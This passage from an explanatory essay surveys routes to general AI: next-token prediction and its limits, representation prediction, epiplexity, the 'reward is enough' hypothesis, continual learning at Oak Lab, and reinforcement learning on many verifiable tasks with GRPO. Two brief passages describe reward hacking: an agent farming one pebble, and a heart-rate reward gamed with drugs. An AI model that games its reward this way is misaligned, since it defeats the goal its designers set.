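Finzi and colleagues reply that a predictor may have to learn things that the process behind the data never used. In one experiment, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. The researchers showed a model the table with some entries removed, then trained it to predict the sequence. The program only had to look up probabilities in the table, but the model learned to use the entries it had and to estimate the missing ones from the sequence as it went. Its final loss matched the theoretical loss for doing both.

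In a harder experiment, the model had to infer hidden bits in the starting state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a fixed rule. It succeeded, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. A murder mystery with enough suspects and misleading clues might likewise take too much computing power to solve.

A model that has learned more than its sources knew may not use that knowledge. A perfect predictor asked to continue a confused detective's notes will name the wrong culprit, because the detective would have. Developers have to find some way to get the model to give the better answer.

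A model trained to predict what people do can sometimes outperform them. Suppose that in every position of a game, 60% of players find the best move and the rest make a variety of mistakes. An accurate predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.6, so a program that always plays the most probable move will play perfectly, which none of the players could. But this only removes mistakes that people do not share. If most players misjudge a position, the most probable move is wrong too. A proof that nobody has found does not appear in the training text, so training does not directly reward the model for being able to produce it.

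### Correct prefixes and planning

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) that teacher forcing can remove the difficult part of a task that requires looking ahead.

Their main example is the path-star task. Several arms run outward from a central node, and each arm is a chain of nodes with arbitrary labels. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the central node, and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between those two nodes. Choosing the first node after the center is hard, because the model has to trace the whole arm to see where it leads. Every later node is easy in training, because the model sees the correct previous node and can look up the next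 link.

With five arms of ten nodes each, a model that has learned only to look up links predicts nine nodes out of ten perfectly. It still has to guess the first, for a loss of $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits. When it writes a path by itself, it picks an arm at random, follows it without a mistake and ends up in the wrong place four times out of five. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

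A model that could plan would save the 2.3 bits, so a model at the minimum of the loss would be able to plan. That minimum is hard to reach in training because once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more about tracing an arm from the later nodes and has to learn the whole skill from the first node alone.

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried hiding the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all of it at once. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently. It finds that models could learn the task with teacher forcing under other conditions, such as training on the same graph with different targets, so part of the problem was how the original experiment presented the task. The difficulty also disappears if the model writes the path backwards from the target, because it can then look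 up every step.

The path-star task shows that next-token prediction can fail to teach planning even when planning would lower the loss. It is much weaker evidence about language models in general, because they train on varied text in which people often write out their intermediate steps.

### Predicting representations

LeCun's joint-embedding approach keeps prediction but changes what the network predicts. One part of an image or video, $x$, is visible, and another part, $y$, is hidden. An encoder $f$ turns each part into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor $g$ tries to get from one to the other:

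$$L=\lVert g(f(x))-f(y)\rVert^2$$

Predicting the pixels in a video of a tree on a windy day requires predicting the position of every leaf. An encoder can omit that detail and still represent the tree. Finzi and colleagues provide some support for this approach. They estimate that more than 99% of the information in a collection of small images was random detail for their models.

If the encoder leaves out everything and gives the same output for every input, $L$ is zero but the network has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it with additional rules that keep the representations varied. The network also now helps to set its own target, so a lower loss no longer means a shorter code, and we can't reliably judge which of two networks is better by comparing their losses.

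In 2025, Meta researchers including LeCun trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in laboratories it had not seen. This is a useful result for a kind of skill that is hard to learn from text, though still far from general competence.

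A small study of a related objective suggests that predicting representations well does not guarantee that they are useful. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) trained encoders on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels. A fixed network saw only parts of each image, and a simple predictor used its output to estimate the encoder's representation of the whole image. One objective rewarded predictable representations, and another rewarded a measure that favours spreading information across many dimensions.

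With the first objective, the predictor removed 83.5% of the error on new images, compared with 18.6% with the second. But a simple classifier identified only 3.3% of images correctly using the more predictable representations, compared with 7.0% using the others. Both scores are very low, even for 1,000 categories, and the ranking might change with longer training. The paper also proves that two representations can score equally well on the second objective even when one allows perfect classification and the other allows only guessing. Someone still has to decide which features matter, as with tokens in text.

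In *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, Šprogar (2025) proposes having systems predict raw binary signals, starting with no knowledge of what the signals mean. He considers this necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

### Epiplexity

The other revision leaves the loss alone and asks which data is worth predicting. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within $T$ steps, and let $|P|$ be the length of program $P$ in bits. The best program is the one that gives the shortest total description:

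$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\right\}$$

The epiplexity is $|P^*|$, the length of that program. The second term, evaluated at $P^*$, measures the part of the data that remains unpredictable. A long string of zeros has very low epiplexity because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. A string of coin tosses also has very low epiplexity, because no program can do better than a short program that gives each side a probability of one half. Data with high epiplexity lies between these extremes and takes a long program to predict well.

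Nobody can search through all the programs, so researchers usually estimate epiplexity as the area between a training run's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss goes 5, 4.5, 4, 3.5, 3, the area is $2+1.5+1+0.5=5$. If it drops from 5 to 3 in one step and stays there, the area is 2, and if it never falls, the area is zero.

Finzi and colleagues tried this on three cellular automata. One produced a repeating pattern that the model learned almost immediately, and another produced output that the model could not predict at all, so both had low epiplexity. The third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the loss kept falling as training went on. But with enough computing power, a model that worked through the automaton's steps one at a time appeared to find the simple rule underneath. The measured epiplexity then dropped sharply, so the amount of structure there is to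 learn depends on the learner.

They also trained models on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, so the second version had a higher loss, but it also had higher epiplexity. Models trained on it predicted their data less well but transferred better, doing equally well on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

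The same measure may help explain why text has been so useful for pretraining. Finzi and colleagues estimate that text has more epiplexity than an equal number of tokens of images or video. If they are right, video is a less promising substitute for scarce text than its huge supply suggests.

Su and colleagues turned epiplexity into a quantity that developers can optimise. Across five types of text, models trained on types with higher epiplexity did better on tests (a correlation of 0.88, though from only five data points). They then adjusted the mixture of text during training to raise the estimated epiplexity as fast as possible. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 43.3% on ten tests, compared with 42.8% for an earlier data selection method and 42.2% with no selection. At 124 million parameters, the new method scored almost the same as the earlier one.

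Their work on generated text shows why the exact reward matters. When they rewarded a generator for text that GPT-2 found probable, its output became extremely repetitive. When they rewarded it using only the learner's loss on the current batch, its output drifted toward noise, which is also a risk for agents rewarded for surprise. The epiplexity reward measured how much each batch improved the learner's predictions on all the text generated so far, and it avoided both problems.

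*PRECOCIAL* (2026) found a similar pattern in programs that generate artificial training data. Higher epiplexity was associated with better prediction of real text after further training (a rank correlation of −0.64 with perplexity, where lower perplexity is better). The final loss on the artificial data had almost no correlation with that perplexity (−0.08). Epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs from a single search.

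These models are all small and the gains are modest, but the idea fills a gap by letting developers choose data without first listing the tasks they care about. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is useful. The complete records of an elaborate but pointless game could have as much epiplexity as a medical library, so a developer who wanted a model to practice medicine would still have to choose the library.

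## The view that a single reward in a rich world is enough

Four DeepMind researchers argue in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that an agent maximising one reward in an environment as complicated as the natural world will acquire perception, memory, language and social skill because it needs them to get the reward. They offer this as an alternative to prediction. They accept that prediction may help a system understand its experience, but object that it provides no rule for choosing what to do, so that even a model that predicts medical text perfectly has no reason to treat anybody.

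David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and his co-author Richard Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Both have since left DeepMind to build systems based on this principle.

### The argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Nothing can do really well in an environment like the natural world without many different abilities.
2. Behaviour that earns the most reward available there must therefore show those abilities, and this is true of almost any reward.
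3. A powerful enough agent that learns by trial and error will come close to that behaviour.
4. Such an agent, in a rich enough environment, would have general intelligence.

Silver and colleagues use the word "hypothesis" for their claim about what reward-maximising behaviour contains, and "conjecture" for their claim that an agent could learn that behaviour. They offer no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take.

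The main example for this view is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To keep hunger down all year, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and bluff rivals so they don't steal the store. It gets no separate training in memory or social intelligence. The single goal also explains how the abilities fit together, whereas anyone who builds them one at a time has to work out how to combine them.

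The reward can be more trivial than food, such as +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent would have to find beaches, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps start a company to collect them. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may hardly matter.

This proposal shrinks the task distribution $D$ in the formula for $J$ to one environment and relies on the variety within it. A fruit-eating animal, for example, encounters a new tree every day and may also face a drought or break a leg. These problems aren't divided into labelled tasks, but an animal that can't generalise from one to the next will go hungry.

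The best evidence for this view is AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the game ended, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and it learned all of these skills together. It also found openings that were new to human players. The same method produced different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe. But chess took a separate training run, and the network that had learned Go could not play it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

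### The charge of circularity

Herbert Roitblat complained in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its supporters repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. The word "rich" is the weak point, because if a rich world is one where no agent can do well without general intelligence, then agents that do well there have it by definition.

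Silver and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They agree that a designer can get any behaviour by inventing a reward for it, such as rewarding an agent for naming objects correctly, and that this would prove nothing. They make the stronger claim that abilities arise from rewards that have no connection with them. AlphaZero is a fair example, since it learned openings in Go although the rules don't mention them. This reply gives the hypothesis some content, but there is still no way to measure how rich an environment is before training begins.

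Pursuing a single reward in a complicated world can also fail to produce many abilities. Bacteria live in the natural world and have far more offspring than people, without developing general intelligence. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, so on their definition a bacterium and a person face different environments. A developer would then have to specify many details of the rich world, including the equivalent of hands, a voice and other people to talk to.

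A complicated world may also contain shortcuts. If the agent earns reward whenever it picks up a round pebble, it can keep dropping and picking up the same one. This could earn more reward than building any company to gather pebbles, and it takes almost no intelligence. Such reward hacking undermines the claim that nearly any reward will do, because how much intelligence the agent needs depends on exactly how the reward is written.

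### Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, an older and similar-sounding idea, holds that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Course slides from McGill University (2022) credit the wording of the hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman. The hypothesis is about which goals a designer can write down, whereas reward-is-enough is about which abilities an agent picks up while pursuing one of them, so either could be true without the other.

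Mathematics can at least settle the older idea. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's current state and action. This is true whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if there is one.

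A small example shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, and in each it leaves by the left door or the right door. We want it to use the same side in both rooms and don't care which. If it picks door $x$ in room 1 and door $y$ in room 2, its value starting from room 1 is

$$V(x,y)=\frac{r_1(x)+\gamma\,r_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Left-left must be at least as good as left-right, so $r_2(L)\ge r_2(R)$. Right-right must be at least as good as right-left, so $r_2(R)\ge r_2(L)$. The two rewards in room 2 are therefore equal, and by the same reasoning so are the two in room 1. All four policies then have the same value, so no reward can favour the two we want. If the state includes the last door used, the designer can solve this by rewarding the agent for choosing the same door again.

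In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. A person's preferences over possible histories correspond to a reward of the usual kind if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: the person can compare any two options, the comparisons are consistent, mixing both options with the same third option doesn't change their order, and no outcome is infinitely more important than another. The fifth limits how adding a step at the start of two histories can affect the choice between them. Someone who wouldn't accept any amount of money for even a tiny increase in the risk of death violates the fourth axiom, so no reward captures that preference exactly.

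These theorems do little to weaken the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which requires only one reward that produces general intelligence. A squirrel can become clever by pursuing food even if some other goal cannot be expressed as a reward. The theorems matter more if the finished system is supposed to pursue any goal a user gives it.

### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues object to compressing everything an agent cares about into one number. They argue that animals have several separate drives, and that artificial agents should likewise receive one reward for each objective. They also think maximising a single number would be too dangerous in a general system.

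Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, scored for speed and safety. Route A scores (10, 0), route B scores (0, 10) and route C scores (4, 4). If the designer adds the scores with weights $w$ and $1-w$, then A gets $10w$, B gets $10(1-w)$ and C always gets 4. The better of A and B always gets at least 5, so the robot never takes C, although many people would prefer it.

Silver and colleagues had already written, correctly, that one number can represent trade-offs and aversion to risk. For example, if the designer uses the lower of the two scores as the reward, C wins by 4 to 0. On a long journey, however, the robot has to keep running totals of speed and safety to calculate that reward, just as the agent in the two rooms has to remember its last door. And if its owner later decides that speed matters more, a robot that has learned only the combined number has to relearn, while one that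 has kept separate estimates can combine them differently.

Sutton defends the single reward for its simplicity. According to the blogger galtay's notes on one of his talks, he wants a system that can learn generally from a single number. McGill University's slides *Reward is Enough* suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title. Vamplew and colleagues make a good case for several rewards in a machine that serves people, but their case is weaker as an explanation of where ability comes from, since AlphaZero learned many skills from one number.

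### Sparse and deceptive rewards

The harder problem is learning from a single reward in a rich world. Clune's two objections to optimising intelligence directly, that the reward would be sparse and deceptive, also apply here.

Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each among 10 options, and gives a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in $10^{20}$ tries. At a million tries a second, that takes about three million years. If the task instead rewards each correct choice immediately, the agent needs about 10 tries per choice, or about 200 in total.

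The same task becomes deceptive if the options are digits and the agent gets one point for every 7 and 100 points for the correct sequence, which contains no 7s. The agent quickly learns to choose 7 twenty times and scores 20 points. Changing any one digit lowers its score to 19, so the feedback keeps it choosing 7s.

An agent that wanders along a beach will soon pick up a pebble, so a reward for collecting pebbles isn't sparse, but it is deceptive. Building a quarrying machine brings no reward until the machine works, and meanwhile the agent gives up the pebbles it could have collected by hand. How much the agent should value later pebbles depends on the discount. With $\gamma=0.99$, a pebble 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 of a pebble now, so even a machine that multiplied the agent's rate of collection by a hundred would not be worth 1,000 steps of work. An agent that maximised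 this reward perfectly would keep picking up pebbles by hand. Silver and colleagues allow the designer to use a discounted sum, a sum over a fixed number of steps or an average, and that choice helps determine which abilities are worth having.

They reply to the worry about sparse reward by pointing out that an agent can learn from much more than the reward itself. It can learn a value function, $V(s)$, which estimates future reward from the state $s$, and then learn from changes in its own estimate:

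$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

If a move from $s$ to $s'$ improves the agent's prediction of future reward, $\delta$ is positive and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move, even if $r$ is zero. In the 20-choice task, one success raises the agent's estimate of the last position's value. Later attempts raise the estimate for the position before it, and so on back to the start. This makes good use of a success, but the agent still has to reach the first one by chance.

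An agent that almost never succeeds at first gets little reward to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against a copy of itself, which was equally weak, so one side won even in the first games. Few other tasks let a beginner win half the time.

Silver and colleagues also mention that an agent can learn by watching others. This is probably their best answer, because an agent that sees somebody complete the 20 choices no longer has to search. It also reopens the argument with those who favour prediction, since human text is a huge record of what other agents have done. A language model that already gets each choice right 80% of the time completes all 20 about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it. Prediction followed by reward therefore needs far fewer attempts to overcome sparse rewards than reward alone.

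Silver and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from reward in complex, unknown environments. They prefer to work on that problem directly because they suspect that the usual simplifications avoid difficulties any broadly capable system will have to face.

### The cost of evolution

Evolution is the one known case of general intelligence arising in this way, and the amount of computation it took is discouraging. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates that all animals' nervous systems performed around $10^{41}$ operations over evolutionary history. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took at most about $4\times10^{25}$, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Cotra's figure is more than a thousand trillion times larger, and it doesn't include simulating the world that the animals lived in.

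Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as only one possible reward, and mutation and crossover as only one way to maximise it. This reply is reasonable, because natural selection gains very little information from each life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter after every batch of data. The computation evolution used is therefore closer to an upper limit on what training would need than to an estimate of it. Nobody knows how much less a better method could need.

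The precedent is also weaker evidence than it seems that rich worlds reliably produce intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that anyone asking the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. We would therefore observe one success whether rich worlds nearly always produce intelligence or almost never do.

Animals do not learn directly from reproductive success. Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution explains the brain an animal is born with, which then learns from internal rewards such as hunger. If so, evolution's very long search also produced the squirrel's "simple" reward.

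### The Era of Experience

If almost any reward will do, the developer's main decision is which world to train the agent in. Silver and colleagues say that intelligence of some form will emerge without particular toys, teachers or libraries, but training in the world of Go produced only a Go player. Simulators are faster than the real world but more limited. AlphaGo Zero, the first version of the program to learn without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. If each game had required an hour of real-world experience, the training would have taken about 560 years.

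Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, choose the real world as the rich environment. They admit that earlier reinforcement learning never got from simulations with one precise reward to real problems with many vague ones. Language models then gained breadth by learning from human data, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of agents to combine that breadth with the ability to discover. These agents would learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years, act through computers and laboratory instruments, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

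Their rewards would also be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened after the agent acted. At present, an expert typically scores a model's advice before anybody has followed it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A grounded reward for a fitness assistant might combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A Spanish tutor's reward might be exam results, and a cooking assistant's might be whether the user liked the cake.

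The world is full of such quantities, but some make much better rewards than others. Tensile strength is a good reward for designing a material, because a simulator can measure it quickly and the design largely determines it. Silver and Sutton also suggest carbon dioxide levels as a reward for an agent that works on global warming. Those levels change over years and for many reasons besides the agent's actions, so the agent would learn almost nothing from them. The heart-rate reward is quick to measure but easy to hack, since certain drugs lower a person's resting heart rate without making them fitter.

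Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let the user adjust the reward. A neural network would take in the user's goal and the available measurements and output the reward as a single number, and it would be trained on the user's satisfaction. They describe this as two levels of optimisation, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below. This is a considerable change from 2021, as they now say that a single fixed reward does not appear to suit an assistant that has to follow arbitrary instructions, though human feedback could still count as the one overall reward. The scheme also brings back human judgement, but people judge after seeing the consequences, when they are better informed.

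The main evidence offered for this view is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step. This is a strong result for learning from experience, but the system began with human proofs and worked in a field with a perfect checker. The other example, DeepSeek's reasoning model, began as a language model trained on human text.

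### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to do without pretraining. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills upwards. This goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and it gives up the easiest known way to deal with sparse reward.

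Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Its backers include the British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026). By September, Silver had added six cofounders, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The company does not appear to have published any results yet.

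Sutton started Oak Lab in 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. They set out their plan in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and base it on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is always far more complicated than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. Two equally large minds can't fully model each other, so even the largest has to rely on rough approximations. The best approximation changes as the agent encounters different parts of the world, so the agent must never stop learning.

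Making the agent bigger may not solve this. *The World Is Bigger!* describes a setting in which an agent of any capacity remains limited because it is part of the environment. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the standard formalism and the standard method of scoring agents both hinder continual learning, and proposes replacements. If that is right, even the formula for $V$ may need revision.

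Sutton and Javed therefore reject simulators that people build. Any simulation is tiny compared with the world, and engineers have to find and correct its mistakes. When the interviewer brought up self-driving cars, many of which learn mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers they had taken. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. Researchers still need somewhere to test such agents, though, and *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) argues for an artificial world too big for the agent to memorise.

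Today's language models mostly stop learning when their developers release them. They can use new information in a conversation, but it doesn't change their parameters. Javed acknowledges that the company Cursor updates its programming models from many users' data at once. An agent with a single stream of experience can't do that, because adjusting a whole network to one new example tends to damage what it has already learned. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Sutton considers it "totally curable".

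His cure has two parts. The first gives each parameter $w_i$ its own step size $\alpha_i$, which the system also learns:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\alpha_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

If two parameters have the same gradient and step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001, a new example changes the first a thousand times as much as the second. Parameters that hold established knowledge would have tiny step sizes and barely change. The second part, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random values to the network, and ordinary training then determines which are useful. Sutton and his colleagues had published this algorithm in *Nature* before the company existed. They showed that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks and that the new units help preserve it. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts into a much better learner in the next couple of years.

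The complete design, described in the abstract of Sutton's NeurIPS talk *The Oak Architecture*, also offers a response to sparse reward. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, makes bringing that feature about a subtask, and learns a behaviour that achieves it. It then learns to predict what the behaviour leads to and plans with those predictions. A squirrel might pick out "nut in paws", learn to get a nut, and then plan its day in terms of nuts instead of muscle movements. Each subtask gives feedback long before the final reward arrives. But the agent has to choose its subtasks well, because it could waste a lifetime of experience on a bad one.

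Sutton says in the podcast that no agent in the field has learned a model and then planned with it. That is too strong, since MuZero, another of Silver's DeepMind systems, learned its own model of Go and of Atari games and planned with it. Javed's narrower claim, that no agent has done this with abstractions it discovered itself, is more defensible.

Oak Lab also appears to have published no results so far. It is only a few months old, and Javed expects the new algorithms to perform worse than existing ones at first. He thinks this is why companies with products to sell won't pursue them.

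## The view that many checkable tasks are enough

Companies with products to sell are mostly betting on a large collection of tasks instead of a single rich world. Dwarkesh Patel describes the bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). If developers train models on millions of tasks with verifiers, in thousands of environments, the models should learn to solve problems in general. They should learn, for example, to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. The developers would then more or less have built AGI.

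In the formula for $J$, this means putting as many tasks as possible into $D$, each with a verifier, and relying on the skill to carry over to the other tasks people do.

### Universe and Gato

An early attempt was OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform with about a thousand environments, most of them browser games. The agent saw the pixels on a screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could practise anything a person can do with a computer. OpenAI hoped to train a single agent that would use its experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly. Jack Clark, who worked on the launch, wrote in *Issue 19* (2016) of his newsletter Import AI that the new "strategic battleground" was environments and computation rather than fixed datasets.

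Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward, which a separate network read from the score on the screen. The agents began with random parameters. They learned Pong in about an hour, but on some browser tasks their random attempts succeeded so rarely that OpenAI had to train them on human demonstrations instead.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described Gato, a DeepMind network trained on 604 tasks. Using the same parameters for every task, it could play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. But as *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) notes, its training was supervised and offline, so Gato learned by imitating recorded behaviour rather than by trial and error for a reward. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), Gato did not yet benefit fully from sharing one network among so many tasks.

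Universe provided rewards, but its agents started with no prior knowledge. Gato was trained without trial and error. Developers now start with a language model trained on trillions of words and then train it further through trial and error.

### How developers build the tasks

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full list of the agent tasks behind one model.

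| Kind of task | Number | Share | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding answers by web search | 50,275 | 59% | Real search tools |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | 29% | Real code |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% | Real programming notebook |
| General tasks | 4,417 | 5% | 1,827 artificial environments |

An AI agent invented the general tasks, which are hard to do but easy to check. In one, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and other rules apply to cheaper hotels. Finding an itinerary that meets the rules takes a long search, but a short program can check one. The agent wrote that program along with the task and then made the task harder in stages.

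Programming is a large part of most such collections because programmers leave many checkable tasks behind. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, a proposed change often comes with a description of the fault, a fix and some tests. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent turn these records into environments. The agent wrote a test script for each one, which had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the repaired code. From 33.3 million proposed changes, they obtained 807,693 environments covering more than 52,000 projects. Other developers disclose smaller numbers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, mentions more than 100,000 programming tasks, and *GLM-5* (2026) mentions more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

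Developers have to invent more of the setting for office tasks. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 43,300 tasks in 4,326 simulated companies. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), also from Xiaomi, describes thousands of workspaces with realistic files and imitations of professional software that reproduce its operations and error messages. The developers can restore each workspace to its starting state after every attempt.

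These totals are hard to compare because some developers count tasks and others count environments. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the number of tasks, environments and attempts per task, each of which a developer can increase independently. A large collection may also go mostly unused. In the *AgentMercury* experiments, training used only 3,200 of the 43,300 tasks.

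At each step of its training, the larger MiMo-V2.6 model made about 25,000 attempts, 16 at each of 1,568 tasks, and a typical attempt ran to more than 100,000 tokens. This stage cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, from 58.4 to 72.6. Training *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) required millions of isolated computers running at once. Its developers used no new learning algorithm after pretraining, and they credit the scale, variety and checkability of the tasks and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is good evidence that the choice of $D$ matters more at present than further work on the learning rule. It is weaker evidence of generality, because the accompanying training curves are for programming benchmarks.

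### Group relative policy optimisation

Training has to turn a verifier's result into a change in the model's parameters. To do this, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for a mathematics model. GRPO's central idea is to compare several attempts at the same task.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The verifier gives the correct ones a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary, is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

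$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The advantage is $(1-0.25)/0.433=+1.73$ for a correct attempt and $(0-0.25)/0.433=-0.58$ for a wrong one. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the six wrong ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Older methods trained a second network to estimate the model's expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward as that estimate.

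The algorithm also limits how far each update can go. Let $r$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The objective for that token is

$$\min\left(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where "clip" replaces a value outside the range with the nearest value inside it. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a correct attempt that started with a probability of 0.50 earns nothing more once its probability passes 0.60. The standard version adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

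Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and succeeds, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction. Mistakes are more common in failed attempts, so the misplaced credit should largely cancel out over many groups, but this averaging is one reason the method needs so many attempts.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight attempts succeed:

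| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. In the table, for example, a lone success gets the strongest push. But when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task.

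A useful task therefore has to match the model's level. If the model succeeds on 25% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures about 90% of the time. If it succeeds on 1%, that happens only about 8% of the time, and the figure is the same at 99%. Doubling the group to 16 attempts raises it to about 15% but takes twice the compute. The DeepSeek-V3.2 team kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 attempts. The MiMo-V2.6 team discarded groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting tasks in advance by how often the model passes them.

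Developers also have to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves. Once practice has raised its success rate on a task from 25% to 99%, the model has almost nothing left to learn from that task.

### Why the skill might be general

Very different kinds of long task share some difficulties. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake that will ruin the task unless it is repaired. An agent that repairs none of these mistakes will finish $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of its attempts. If it learns to notice and repair nine out of ten, it will finish about 90%. The calculation is the same whether the agent is repairing software or organising a conference. Some of the same habits also help with both, such as checking a result before relying on it, trying a second approach when the first fails, and keeping track of what remains to be done. For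 a model trained on enough different tasks, learning these habits once might be easier than learning a separate version for each task.

Patel estimates that humans learn about a million times more efficiently than models do during training. The optimists he describes reply that developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions. They argue that users need a model to learn quickly within a session, from the documents, instructions and error messages it is given, and that models have been getting better at this.

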